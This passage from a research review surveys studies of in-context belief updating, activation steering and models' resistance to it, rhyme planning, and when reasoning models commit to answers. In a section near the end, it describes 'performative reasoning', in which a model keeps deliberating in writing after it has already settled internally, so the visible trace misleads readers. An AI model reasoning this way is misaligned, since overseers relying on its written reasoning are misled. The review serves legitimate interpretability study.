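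Suppose the odds that a text is about tides start at 1 to 9, and each of its first four sentences is three times as likely in a text about tides as in any other. The odds become $\frac{1}{9} \times 3^4 = 9$, or 9 to 1, and the probability rises from 10% to 90%. A fifth sentence that favours other subjects by 3 to 1 lowers the odds to 3 to 1. Tides are still the more likely subject, so an ideal reasoner stays on the topic. A second contrary sentence would make the odds even, and it would take a third to make another subject more likely.

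A model that stays on its topic after one contrary sentence may therefore be behaving correctly. In this account, its belief depends on all the evidence so far, whereas in the Markov model that Simhi and colleagues use for behaviour across turns, the next turn depends only on the current one.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned this idea into a formula for what language models actually do. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, to which they add a term for activation steering:

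$$\log \frac{P(c \mid x)}{P(c' \mid x)} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha} + a m$$

Here $b$ is the logarithm of the prior odds, $N$ is the number of examples in the context that fit the concept, and $\gamma$ sets how much evidence they provide. $m$ is the steering strength, and $a$ converts it into log-odds. Steering adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the context contains, so it acts as a change in the prior.

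If the exponent $\alpha$ is 0, every example adds the same amount of evidence, as in the simple calculation for the tides case. If $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples. With $\alpha = 0.5$, four sentences provide only twice the evidence of one, which raises odds of 1 to 9 only to even. Bigelow and colleagues chose this form because earlier studies had found that models' predictions improve as a power of the context length.

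Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the concept takes over:

$$N^* = \left(-\frac{am + b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

In the tides example with $\alpha = 0.5$, this number is four. Steering that triples the prior odds reduces it to one. Modest steering can therefore change the model's behaviour suddenly if the context has already brought the model close to the threshold.

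Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B with five personas, including a psychopath and a moral nihilist. The model read up to 128 statements, each labeled yes or no for whether the persona would agree, then responded to a new one. For each persona, the researchers combined 25 example counts with 29 steering strengths and averaged the results over 100 random contexts. At steering strengths left out of the fit, the formula's predictions correlated with the model's probabilities at r = 0.98. The correlation was 0.97 for the point at which the persona took over. For two other models of similar size, the correlations were 0.97 and 0.98 for the probabilities, and 0.91 and 0.97 for the takeover point.

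These numbers are impressive, but it's easy to read too much into them. The fit used four free parameters for each persona and model, and it describes averages, not individual contexts. Many of the averages also lie on a long plateau near 1, where a rising curve will almost always fit well. Most importantly, every example agreed with the persona, so the experiment shows how a belief builds up but not how it responds to contradiction.

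The derivation multiplies the number of supporting examples minus the number of contrary ones by $\gamma N^{-\alpha}$. This implies that in the tides example with $\alpha = 0.5$, a contrary fifth sentence would roughly halve the odds, from even to about 1 to 2, while the ideal reasoner's odds would fall by a factor of three. Bigelow and colleagues didn't test this case.

### Resistance or correct inference?

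To tell resistance from correct inference, we need to know how much evidence it takes to move a prediction, compared with how much evidence went into it. The prediction itself doesn't reveal this. Someone who has no initial view of a coin's bias and sees $k$ heads in $n$ tosses should give heads a probability of

$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

on the next toss. After one head in two tosses this is 0.5, and after twenty heads in forty it is also 0.5. One more head raises the first value to 0.6 and the second to only 0.51. The second belief is harder to move, and rightly so.

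Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, based an experiment on this. They gave models a set of old coin tosses, followed by $m_{\text{new}}$ new ones, and asked for an estimate of the coin's bias. By varying the share of heads in each part, they measured how strongly the final estimate depended on the old tosses ($\beta_{\text{old}}$) and on the new ones ($\beta_{\text{new}}$). The weight of the old belief, expressed as a number of new tosses, is

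$$w = m_{\text{new}} \, \frac{\beta_{\text{old}}}{\beta_{\text{new}}}$$

An ideal observer would give 64 old tosses a weight of 64. A larger weight would indicate that the model resists changing its belief, and a smaller one that it gives up its belief too easily.

In nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, 64 coin tosses written out one by one had a weight of only 20 to 53, so all nine models were too easy to move. When the prompt summarized the same tosses ("so many heads, so many tails"), the weight ranged from 9 to 151. Qwen3.8-27B gave the written-out tosses a weight of 38, which made it too easy to move, and the summary a weight of 151, which made it far too hard to move. Larger models came no closer to the correct value.

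Layout also mattered. When Li and colleagues put sixteen new tosses on a separate line, Llama-3.1-8B adjusted its prediction of the next toss more than it should have. When they added the same tosses to the end of the old line, the prediction didn't change at all. Either result alone would be misleading about how readily the model's predictions change with new evidence.

Li and colleagues propose that the models carry forward an answer but no count of the evidence behind it, and recalculate the weight of that evidence from the text each time. This is consistent with a model retrieving or recomputing a concept at each token. When three of the models reasoned in writing first, they wrote down the counts, and the weight of the 64 tosses came out between 58 and 67 in either format, which also fits the proposal.

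The coin tests also qualify the idea that steering changes the prior. A steering vector applied throughout acts as a constant shift. But when Li and colleagues applied one only once, at the end of the old tosses, sixteen new tosses removed most of its effect in two models, while a neutral passage of the same length did not.

Topics and opinions have no exact answer to compare with, but we can still test whether the order of the evidence changes a model's conclusion. An ideal reasoner would reach the same conclusion from independent pieces of evidence in any order. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) placed one piece of evidence at the first, fourth, seventh or tenth position among neutral filler. In four models, the evidence changed the stated belief more when it came first. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) gave models balanced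 documents for and against a claim, and putting the supportive ones first made the models more likely to keep their prior belief. In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), a language model's predictions after seeing the same data depended on the order, while a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method, always ended in the same state.

These order effects are better evidence of resistance than a model staying on its topic, because early material influences the result more than it should as evidence. But writers often put the main point first, so order can be relevant in ordinary prose, and a model may have learned to give early material more weight.

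*DERELAB* (2026) tested contradiction directly, using conclusions that new information can overturn. Models handled updates that supported their current conclusion better than updates that contradicted it. The gap stayed the same or grew in all six models retested with the questions in reverse order. But contradictory updates may be harder to process because the model has to work out what no longer follows, which makes the gap more ambiguous than the order effects. A model might also give its own earlier answer more or less weight than outside evidence.

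### Repeating the same assertion

Unlike the sentences in the tides example, an exact repetition is not new evidence. Someone who hears the same speaker make the same claim ten times has learned little more than after the first time, so an ideal reasoner's odds should soon stop rising.

In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (ICML, 2026), Hu, Luo and colleagues examined how transformers respond to a prompt that contains a question, an assertion of some answer repeated $N$ times, and a cue to respond. They prove that as $N$ grows, the activations at the cue approach a limit, and so do the log-odds between the asserted answer and the model's original answer. The model eventually switches to the asserted answer if the limiting log-odds favour it, but even endless repetition can't make the model switch if they favour the original.

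The proof relies on attention computing a weighted average. Each new copy of the assertion adds more of the same vectors, so the average converges instead of growing. The models in question encode distance by rotating the vectors that attention compares, so the weight of a copy varies with how far back it is. This variation follows a regular, bounded pattern and averages out over many copies. Hu and colleagues show that once the average converges in one layer, it converges in the next, and so on up to the last.

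The theorem assumes an unlimited context window and activations that stay within fixed bounds. If the activations are bounded, the log-odds are bounded too, whatever the context contains, so the theorem comes close to assuming that the prediction cannot drift without limit. The proof also shows that the prediction settles instead of fluctuating within those bounds. The bounds also mean that the formula of Bigelow and colleagues, in which evidence grows forever, can hold only over a limited range.

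The averaging argument also implies that the question's share of attention shrinks towards zero as the copies multiply, because the question has a fixed number of tokens. In the strict limit, its wording should no longer matter, except through the choice of which answers to compare. This seems to conflict with the paper's description of the limit as dependent on the question. At realistic lengths the question can still matter, because some attention heads may give its tokens far more weight than the copies.

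Hu and colleagues tested six models with up to 7 billion parameters, using up to 1,000 repetitions. Some answers flipped almost at once, some only after many repetitions, and some never. The predicted probabilities eventually levelled off. The researchers estimated this limit for each question and used it to predict whether the answer would flip. At 1,000 repetitions, the predictions were right in 80% of cases where the assertion pushed a correct answer towards a wrong one, and in 82% where it pushed a wrong answer towards the correct one. However, the estimate uses activations from the same long prompt, so it supports the theory but is of little use for predicting flips from a short prompt.

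Hu and colleagues go somewhat too far in concluding that repetition does not act as accumulating evidence. The theorem limits the effect of repetition, but where that limit is high enough, an answer can change after many repetitions that contain no new information. An ideal reasoner would have no reason to change its mind so late.

The theorem also requires the copies to be identical, but generated text usually restates a point in new words. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* compared paraphrases of one document with separate documents and found that the paraphrases were often about as persuasive as the separate documents. If a model treats its own restatements as it treats those paraphrases, each paragraph on a topic will make another more likely, even when it adds nothing new.

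## What happens when a concept is forced into a model's activations?

When a text is about tides, it makes sense for a model to keep writing about tides, so it is hard to tell persistence from correct inference. Activation steering can avoid this problem because an experimenter can activate a concept that nothing in the text supports, then watch whether the model returns to its task. If the experimenter stops steering partway through generation, any remaining effect must come from something the steering left behind.

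### Steering at every token

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models 38 practical questions, such as how to calculate probability or fold a fitted sheet. While a model answered, they boosted one SAE latent that had nothing to do with the question. If $h_t$ is the residual stream at token $t$ in the chosen layer, $d$ the latent's direction and $b$ the strength of the boost, the model continued its computation from

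$$h_t' = h_t + b\,d$$

at every token it generated. To keep the latent irrelevant, the researchers excluded the 100 latents that were most active when the model answered the same question normally. Where the latents had labels, they also dropped the more abstract ones, because it is easier to recognise that a reply has drifted towards Hawaiian tourism than towards a certain conversational style.

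A weak boost changes nothing and a very strong one produces gibberish, so for each latent McKenzie and colleagues looked for a middle strength at which first attempts averaged 30 on a relevance scale of 0 to 100. Without steering, the models averaged between 88 and 92. A separate model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, divided each reply into attempts and scored each one. It counted a new attempt only where the reply openly started again, with words such as "Wait, that's not right."

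In one example, McKenzie and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate probability while they boosted a latent for human body positions. The model wrote that the method depends on "the position of the body" and suggested standing with feet together, leaning forward and counting each "zap" felt. It moved on to the sitting position, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained that probability is a branch of mathematics. The judge scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75, though the second still included an irrelevant reference to Snell's law, which belongs to optics.

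Llama-3.3-70B restarted like this in 7.4% of 4,877 steered replies, and in 3.8% its last attempt scored higher than its first. The other four models, Llama-3.1-8B and three Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, restarted in at most 1.2% of replies and improved in under 1%. Without steering, no model restarted in any of 7,892 trials. McKenzie and colleagues call the behaviour endogenous steering resistance. The behaviour doesn't depend on SAE latents, since Llama-3.3-70B also improved in 3.6% of 278 replies when steered with directions from random Wikipedia articles.

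Explicit recovery is therefore rare, even in the model that shows it most. The 7.4% understates how often the model restarted when it needed to, because it also counts replies that needed no recovery. First attempts tended to be either mostly on topic or completely derailed, so the average score of 26 suggests that perhaps three in ten replies needed none. The restart rate among the rest would then be about one in ten.

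The judge also didn't count silent recovery, in which a reply drifts back to the question without comment. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second judge that rated gradual returns from 0 to 10, but dropped it after a blind check in which a human gave an average of 3.3 to replies the judge had rated 8 or higher. The study therefore can't rule out that the smaller models recover silently as often as the large one. The large model was also trained differently from the others, and the researchers chose its steering layer partly because recoveries were easier to see there. So the results don't establish that resistance grows with size.

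### What sets off a restart

Off-topic text is enough to make a model restart its answer, even when there is no steering to detect. McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic replies and used them as prefills for the same model without steering. The model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the prefill, and about 95% of these restarts improved the answer. On the same questions with steering on, it restarted in only 2–3% of replies, and only about half of the restarts helped. Part of the difference in frequency comes from selection, because the test used only long off-topic replies, which excluded questions on which the steered model had restarted early.

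The roughly nine in ten cases in which the unsteered model did not restart are more interesting for persistence, because only the text could still keep the model off topic. If it carried on about body positions, that would be persistence through the text alone. But it may have returned to the question without announcing it, which the judge didn't count as a restart.

A restart also puts on-topic text into the context, which might by itself keep the rest of the reply on topic. McKenzie and colleagues tested this in 447 recoveries, using a simpler relevance score and leaving the steering on. Steered replies with no prefix averaged 8.7. When the reply began with ordinary on-topic text of the same length as the recovered part of the original reply, the steered continuation averaged 30.4. The model's own text after a restart averaged 54.5. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that recent on-topic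 text explains about half of the quality of the recovered text, and that the other half needs another explanation.

That other half is weaker evidence of an internal defence than it seems. The study defines a recovery as a reply whose last attempt improved on its first. If the researchers chose the 447 cases by that definition, the text after the restart had already been selected for relevance, unlike the continuations they compared it with. Another difference is that the context after a restart contains a mistake and an explicit rejection of it, which may steer the model away from the unwanted topic better than a neutral prefix can. McKenzie and colleagues mention this second possibility.

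They also looked for latents involved in restarting by pairing the model's normal answers with the right and wrong questions, and found 26 whose activity differed between the two. Setting these to zero during steering reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% of replies and improvements from 3.8% to 2.8%. Doing the same to random latents with similar activity changed little (7.9% restarts and 4.2% improvements). On 20 new questions, improvements fell from 12 of 239 replies to 9 of 238, a difference too small to mean much.

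These 26 latents contribute to restarting, but what they represent is unclear. About half of them were no more active on mismatched answers than on matched ones, so they don't all appear to be off-topic detectors. On the new questions, removing only the latents that respond more to matched answers reduced restarts about as much as removing only the others. Removing all 26 still left three quarters of the restarts.

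Prompting and fine-tuning both made models restart more often under steering, but neither made the restarts more likely to succeed. When the prompt told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, it restarted in 31.7% of replies and improved in 14.8%. The share of restarts that helped stayed at about half. McKenzie and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on synthetic answers that wander off, admit the error and start again. They computed the training loss only on the recovery, so that the model wouldn't learn to wander. The more of these examples the training data contained, the more often the model restarted. They tested only one training recipe, without steering during training, so another might do better.

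The main objection to using this study as evidence about persistence is that the researchers boosted the latent at every token, including those after a restart. The study therefore measures how well a model counteracts a constant disturbance and can't show how long the concept would have lasted without the boost. If anything persists in these experiments, it is the user's question, which stays in the context and occasionally influences the output more than the boosted latent does.

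### Switching the steering off

Once steering stops, its effect can reach later tokens only through the cache or through the words that the model wrote under its influence.

In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered models only at the last token of the prompt, or for five tokens starting there. They tested four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on five tasks: refusing harmful requests, sentiment, politeness, and two ways of formatting the answer to a mathematics problem. Brief steering often kept much of the effect of steering throughout, and it damaged the models' general abilities less. The formatting tasks are the most informative about persistence because the model reasons through the problem first, and the format appears only at the end, well after the steering has stopped.

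However, Zhu and Zhu chose the strength separately for each duration, from options between 0.01 and 10, so a one-token push could be much stronger than a continuous one. Their own analysis of a single attention head shows why this matters. Suppose a later token gives attention weight $a_i$ to each position $i$ in a set $S$, and the experimenter steers all of these positions with strength $\lambda$. Steering only position $j$ has about the same effect on the head's output if its strength is

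$$\beta = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i \in S} a_i}{a_j}$$

If ten positions are weighted equally, a push at only one of them has to be ten times as strong to match pushes at all ten. The experiments therefore show how much a brief push can achieve, but not how quickly a push of a given strength fades.

Zhu and Zhu say that their behavioural results can't distinguish the effect of an altered internal state from the influence of the generated text. In one of their examples, steering at the last prompt token made the model begin its reply with "Sorry", and the rest of the reply was a refusal. A model that has written "Sorry" will usually go on to refuse even if no trace of the steering remains in its activations.

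*Leverage Is Not Reach* (Liu, 2026) identifies a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that makes the model multiply when asked to add, and one in Qwen3-4B that makes it answer English prompts in Chinese. Liu steered each model along the direction that its neuron writes to the residual stream, then stopped steering. The multiplication persisted in 8% to 33% of cases, and the Chinese in 83% to 100%.

Liu then forced the Qwen model's reply to open in Chinese without steering the model. The reply continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts, compared with none of 12 when it opened normally. A Chinese opening is therefore enough to explain why the language persisted, without assuming that the neuron had put the model into a lasting state. The arithmetic switch probably reverted because the plus sign in the question continued to favour addition, whereas a few Chinese characters largely settle the language of the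 next sentence. With only a dozen prompts the percentages are rough, but the contrast between the two behaviours is large.

If words carry most of the effect, the cache should contribute little once the words are held fixed. *VERS* (2026) tested this by steering a reasoning model at the paragraph breaks of its answers, about 36 times in one answer. It then ran 789 of the resulting answers (1.93 million tokens) through the model with and without the edits. Because the text was identical, any difference between the runs at the unsteered tokens had to come through the cache, and the runs differed "very little" there. But paragraph breaks made up only 3–5% of the tokens, so edits at more positions might have had a larger effect.

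The cache can carry a concept, as it did with the "lightning" that Gurnee and colleagues inserted. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) presents a method that edits the stored keys and values at one position of the prompt, once, before the reply begins. Every later token can attend to the altered entries. This does not isolate the cache's effect either, because once the edit has changed the first few words of the reply, those words influence the rest.

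A concept might also persist because the model converts it into a new internal representation. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) looked for this within a single pass through the layers. It added a steering vector at one layer and subtracted the same vector at a later one, leaving in place everything the layers in between had computed from it. If those layers had already converted the vector, its effect on the answer should have survived the subtraction. In all fourteen cases, the effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late in the network, from about layer 22 in a Qwen model and layer 18 in a Llama model. The answer therefore depended on the vector itself through much of the network, which counts against the idea that a brief push quickly creates a self-sustaining state.

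None of these experiments gives a half-life in tokens for a forced concept, and there may be no single value. In Li and colleagues' coin tests, new tosses removed most of the effect of a single push, but neutral text did not. How long a forced concept lasts seems to depend less on how many tokens follow than on whether they contradict it.

### Replacing a planned rhyme

Poetry allows a stricter test, because a rhyme at the end of a line can depend on a decision made before the line begins. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." They decomposed the model's activations into features, which are similar to SAE latents. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

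The researchers then changed the plan at that point. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that led up to "habit" instead. They also tried inserting a different word. The model had originally followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light," with a line ending in "night", but when they inserted "green", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), which reviews the experiment, reports that the line ended with the inserted word in 70% of cases across 25 randomly chosen poems.

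Here too, part of the effect could have come from the text. Once the model has written "Upon the meadow's verdant", the word "green" is likely without any plan. But the researchers also ran a test in which they kept the original line fixed and measured only the probability of its last word. Steering at the line break still changed that probability, while steering at any other position had no effect. The words in between were the same, so the activations at the line break must have carried the new plan to the end of the line. This is the best evidence that a forced concept can persist after the steering stops without help from the text, but it comes from a single poem, and the researchers didn't report how strong the steering was. They also found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

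Experiments on open models have had mixed results. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters to test whether those words prepare for the new rhyme. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for its rhyme sound and boosted those for a different sound. The larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is fairly high given that they rhymed correctly only about 60% of the time without steering.

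But the rewritten lines did little to prepare for the new rhyme. When Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the original and rewritten lines, the steered model completed both with the new rhyme about equally often. They also traced how the unsteered model finds a rhyme. It starts the second line with little planning, then, near the end of that line, attends back to the end of the first line and retrieves the rhyme sound from there. The rhyme persists as a record that the model looks up when needed, much as Sonnet 4.5 did with characters' emotions.

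If a model gets the rhyme from somewhere other than the line break, changing its activations at the line break should have little effect. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found this in nearly every model they tested. They replaced the activations at one position with activations from a poem that had a different rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, doing this at the line break had almost no effect, although probes could detect the coming rhyme there. Doing it at the last word of the first line readily changed the rhyme.

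Gemma-3-27B was the exception. In its early layers the rhyme depended on the last word of the first line, but from around layer 30 it depended on the line break instead, and replacing the activations at the line break produced the other rhyme in up to 63% of lines. Five attention heads carried most of the rhyme information from the word to the line break. Gemma's behaviour resembles what Anthropic found in Haiku, but size alone can't explain it, since the Llama model is more than twice as large and didn't behave this way.

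Jacopin tried the original intervention on models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and got an almost opposite result. In the condition where steering at the line break was most effective, the inserted word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme at the end of the line did not change. Jacopin had selected features by the words they make the model write. This favours features that affect the output immediately, so the test could have missed a plan stored in other features.

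To check, he replaced the entire activation at the line break, in every layer, with the one from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. Only 11 of 1,260 lines used the new rhyme, compared with 4 without the replacement. These small models probably get the rhyme from the last word of an earlier line, as most of Ma and Rui's models did. If so, nothing placed at the line break could last until the end of the next line.

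## When does a reasoning model settle on an answer?

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. Much of that text reads as though the question were still open, even though the model may have settled on an answer much earlier. To find out when this happens, researchers look for the point of commitment, after which further reasoning no longer changes the answer.

### Interrupting the model or reading its activations

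One way to find when a model settles on an answer is to force it to answer early. The experimenter cuts the reasoning trace after a sentence, adds the marker that ends the reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and records what the model generates next. Repeating this after every sentence gives a series of answers, and the last change in the series marks the point where the model settled. Forcing needs no extra training, but the forced answer may differ from the one the model would reach if it kept reasoning, as Zhou and colleagues found when they planted wrong answers in reasoning traces.

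The other method is to train a probe on activations from many finished traces, with each trace's final answer as the label, and then apply it to new traces at positions before the answer appears. This doesn't require interrupting the model and takes little compute once the probe is trained. But a probe learns whatever helps it predict the label, which may be something other than the model's decision.

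Restarting a model from each point in its reasoning and checking whether it reaches the same answer can help show when it settled on that answer. The test is uninformative if the software always picks the most probable token, because the model will reproduce the same text from every point. Sampling many continuations avoids this problem but takes much more computation.

### An exact definition

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, define the moment of commitment for questions with a fixed set of possible answers. Take a yes-or-no question. After each token $t$, they add up the probabilities that the model gives to a list of phrases expressing "yes", do the same for "no", and take the logarithm of the ratio:

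$$\delta_t = \log\frac{P_t(\text{yes})}{P_t(\text{no})}$$

Let $a_t$ be the answer in the lead at token $t$, $a^*$ the answer the model eventually gives, and $\tau_{\text{onset}}$ the first token at which a reader can tell the answer from the text. The commitment time is

$$\tau_{\text{commit}} = \min\{t < \tau_{\text{onset}} : a_t = a^*,\ |\delta_t| \ge \gamma,\ a_s = a^* \text{ for all } t \le s < \tau_{\text{onset}}\}$$

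Commitment is the earliest point at which the eventual answer leads by a sufficient margin and never loses the lead. Zhang and colleagues set the margin $\gamma$ to 2, which corresponds to a share of about 0.88 for the leading answer. The lead time is the number of tokens between commitment and onset.

Suppose a model has to say whether a sum is even. It writes five steps and then, at step 6, the verdict "yes". These invented numbers give the share for "yes" after each step:

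| Step | Share for "yes" | $\delta$ | Leading answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | −0.41 | no |
| 2 | 0.10 | −2.20 | no |
| 3 | 0.55 | +0.20 | yes |
| 4 | 0.92 | +2.44 | yes |
| 5 | 0.75 | +1.10 | yes |

"Yes" takes the lead for good at step 3, but the margin is too small. Step 4 meets every condition, so it is the commitment time, and the lead time is two steps. The drop at step 5 doesn't matter because "yes" stays ahead. An observer who stopped the model at its first confident answer would have stopped at step 2 and recorded "no". The observer also couldn't have identified step 4 as the commitment time when it happened, because the definition depends on later steps.

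Zhang and colleagues applied the definition to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had to fill in a short template ending in a verdict. When asked whether the sum of four numbers was even, the model gave its verdict at token 43 on average and committed to it 17 tokens earlier. When asked which of two sums was larger, it committed only a few tokens into the reply, 31 tokens before giving its verdict at about token 37. The difference makes sense because a model can often guess the larger sum without calculating, but has to do some arithmetic to tell whether a sum is even.

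The model got the comparison wrong in about one case in six, and in eight of the wrong replies it had settled on the wrong answer about 19 tokens before stating it. The measure therefore tracks the answer the model will give, even when that answer is wrong. The lead time in tokens also depends on the template, because the model still has to fill in the remaining lines after it finishes the arithmetic. A stricter version of the experiment, in which every reply had a readable verdict, gave shorter but still positive lead times.

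### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, made three open models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B) give an answer after every sentence of their reasoning. The questions came from competition mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science. They define the commitment boundary as the sentence that most increases the model's confidence in its leading answer. In the example above, that confidence rises by 0.30 at step 2 and by 0.37 at step 4, so the boundary falls at step 4, which is also the commitment time. The two measures can differ. If the share at step 4 had been only 0.84, the boundary would have fallen at step 2, on an answer the model then dropped. In the study's traces, nearly all confident guesses after the boundary matched the final answer.

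The shift was usually sharp. In 3,119 traces from gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. When the shift occurred depended mostly on the model. Gemma often reached it after 13–23% of the reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%.

Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace in which the model was already right without reasoning or in which reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5. This is a good control because it removes questions on which the answer had no reason to change. It also affects how to interpret a sharp boundary. When a model can't solve a mathematics problem at sight, its confidence should jump when it finishes the decisive calculation, so a sharp boundary there looks more like finding the answer than refusing to reconsider it.

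Scalena and colleagues call the reasoning after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer. This is partly because they locate the boundary in hindsight. If a later check had found a mistake and changed the answer, the boundary would have come later. Checks after the boundary therefore never change the answer, though they may still have been worth making.

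A test with corrupted numbers avoids this circularity. On problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the researchers changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces by up to five and then made the model answer. The answer stayed the same in 95% of runs when they corrupted 20% of the numbers after the boundary, but in only 61% when they cut the trace at the boundary and corrupted 20% of the numbers before it. When they corrupted half the numbers, these rates fell to 72% and 27%.

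So the text before the boundary matters much more, but the text after it still has some influence, since corrupting half its numbers changed more than a quarter of the answers. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because the runs with a corrupted ending kept the intact calculation that had produced the answer, while the runs with a corrupted beginning had no later text in which to recover.

A system that can detect the boundary can stop the model early. Scalena and colleagues trained probes to detect whether the model had no confident guess, a temporary one or its final one. Stopping when a probe detected the final guess shortened traces by up to 55% at the median, with little loss of accuracy. The largest reduction was for Gemma on the mathematics questions used for training, where the probe signalled the final guess too early in 16% of traces and missed the boundary in 25%. For gpt-oss-20b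 on the same questions, the reduction was 35%.

### How often the answer changes

*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines the point of decision as the last time the forced answer switches. In the five-step example that would be step 3, since this definition requires no margin. Forced answers often flip for a sentence or two and then flip back, so Datta and colleagues also counted switches after smoothing, which accepts a new answer only if it holds for several sentences.

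For Qwen3-4B, the answer changed in only 32% of questions, and the model wrote 760 more tokens on average after its last switch. The average hides large differences between tasks:

| Task for Qwen3-4B | Questions with a lasting change of answer | Lasting switches per question |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 1% | 0.02 |
| Multiple choice | 33% | 0.61 |
| Writing a search query | 37% | 0.41 |
| Mathematics with a numeric answer | 77% | 1.64 |

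The paper's title describes tool selection well and mathematics badly. Gpt-oss-20b changed its numeric answer even more often, in about 86% of problems. The sample contained half as many mathematics problems as questions of each other kind, which lowers the overall figure.

Across the models and tasks, roughly half the reasoning came after the last switch in the answer. This is weak evidence of an early decision, because an answer that switched exactly once, at a random point, would also leave half the trace after the switch on average. The savings from stopping early are more informative. With a probe deciding when to stop, Qwen3-4B used 500 fewer tokens per question and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On numeric problems, using 1,000 fewer tokens lowered accuracy by about four percentage points.

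### Easy questions and hard ones

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared both methods with what a reader could learn from the text. They tested DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B on questions from MMLU-Redux and GPQA-Diamond. MMLU-Redux is a corrected collection of multiple-choice exam questions that mostly need recall, while GPQA-Diamond requires several steps of graduate-level science. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label each partial trace with the answer it pointed to, or as not yet revealing one.

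On MMLU-Redux, probes and forced answers predicted the final choice well from the start, long before the reader could. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues summarised the gap between methods as the average difference between the probe's rate of improvement and the reader's. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on the harder GPQA-Diamond. GPT-OSS showed a much weaker contrast, with 0.435 and 0.227.

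In performative reasoning, the model keeps deliberating in writing without revealing an answer it already strongly favours. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, while the probe's confidence in one of them stayed above 90%. The trace was therefore a poor guide to the model's state. No good objection came up, so this example can't tell us whether the model would have ignored one.

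Smaller models tend to settle on an answer later, as models do on harder questions. On MMLU-Redux, the probe for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 performed near chance at first and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. A small model may need to reason through a question that a large one can answer from recall. As models improve, more questions should be easy for them, so early answers should become more common even if the models are no more resistant to changing their answers.

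DeepSeek-R1 also changed its answer on some of the easier questions. One question was what Python 3 prints for a line of code written in the style of Python 2. The probe at first favoured the option that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence reached 90% after the model had considered each choice. At step 38, the model itself raised the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer.

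Backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realisations are generally more than decoration. Boppana and colleagues found that they made up 2.0% of the steps in traces where the probe's confidence began above 90% and never fell below it, compared with 4.5% in the other traces. The researchers couldn't establish whether the text or the probe changes first. The order varied with the model, the dataset and the size of the window they used.

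Scalena and colleagues also found real revisions in mathematics. Many traces went straight from no confident guess to the final answer, but a good number contained one or more confident guesses that the model later replaced. The replaced guesses had an average probability of 0.69, and the traces containing them were more than twice as long as the rest (688 tokens versus 306). Separate attempts at the same problem tended to pass through the same guesses, so random noise can't explain them. Some could be intermediate results that the model gave only because the experimenter interrupted it, in which case replacing them would not be a full change of mind.

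The difference between a low-confidence guess and a confident one also matters for interpreting the switches in Datta and colleagues' mathematics problems. A model forced to answer before it has calculated anything will produce some number, and replacing that number later requires no real revision. The 77% figure is therefore good evidence that reasoning determines the answer, but it overstates how often the model gives up an answer it had settled on.

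On tasks that can't be solved by recognising a pattern, the answer may not be available early. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested problems such as deciding whether a count is odd or even, or whether a path forms a cycle. The probability of the final answer stayed flat until about one step before the end of the reasoning. In the counting problem, it rose only after the model had gone through every digit. Even on harder benchmarks, though, models usually last change their answer well before the reasoning ends. Datta and colleagues found that 32–67% of reasoning tokens came after that change on GPQA-Diamond, AIME 2026 and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

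### Decisions visible before the reasoning starts

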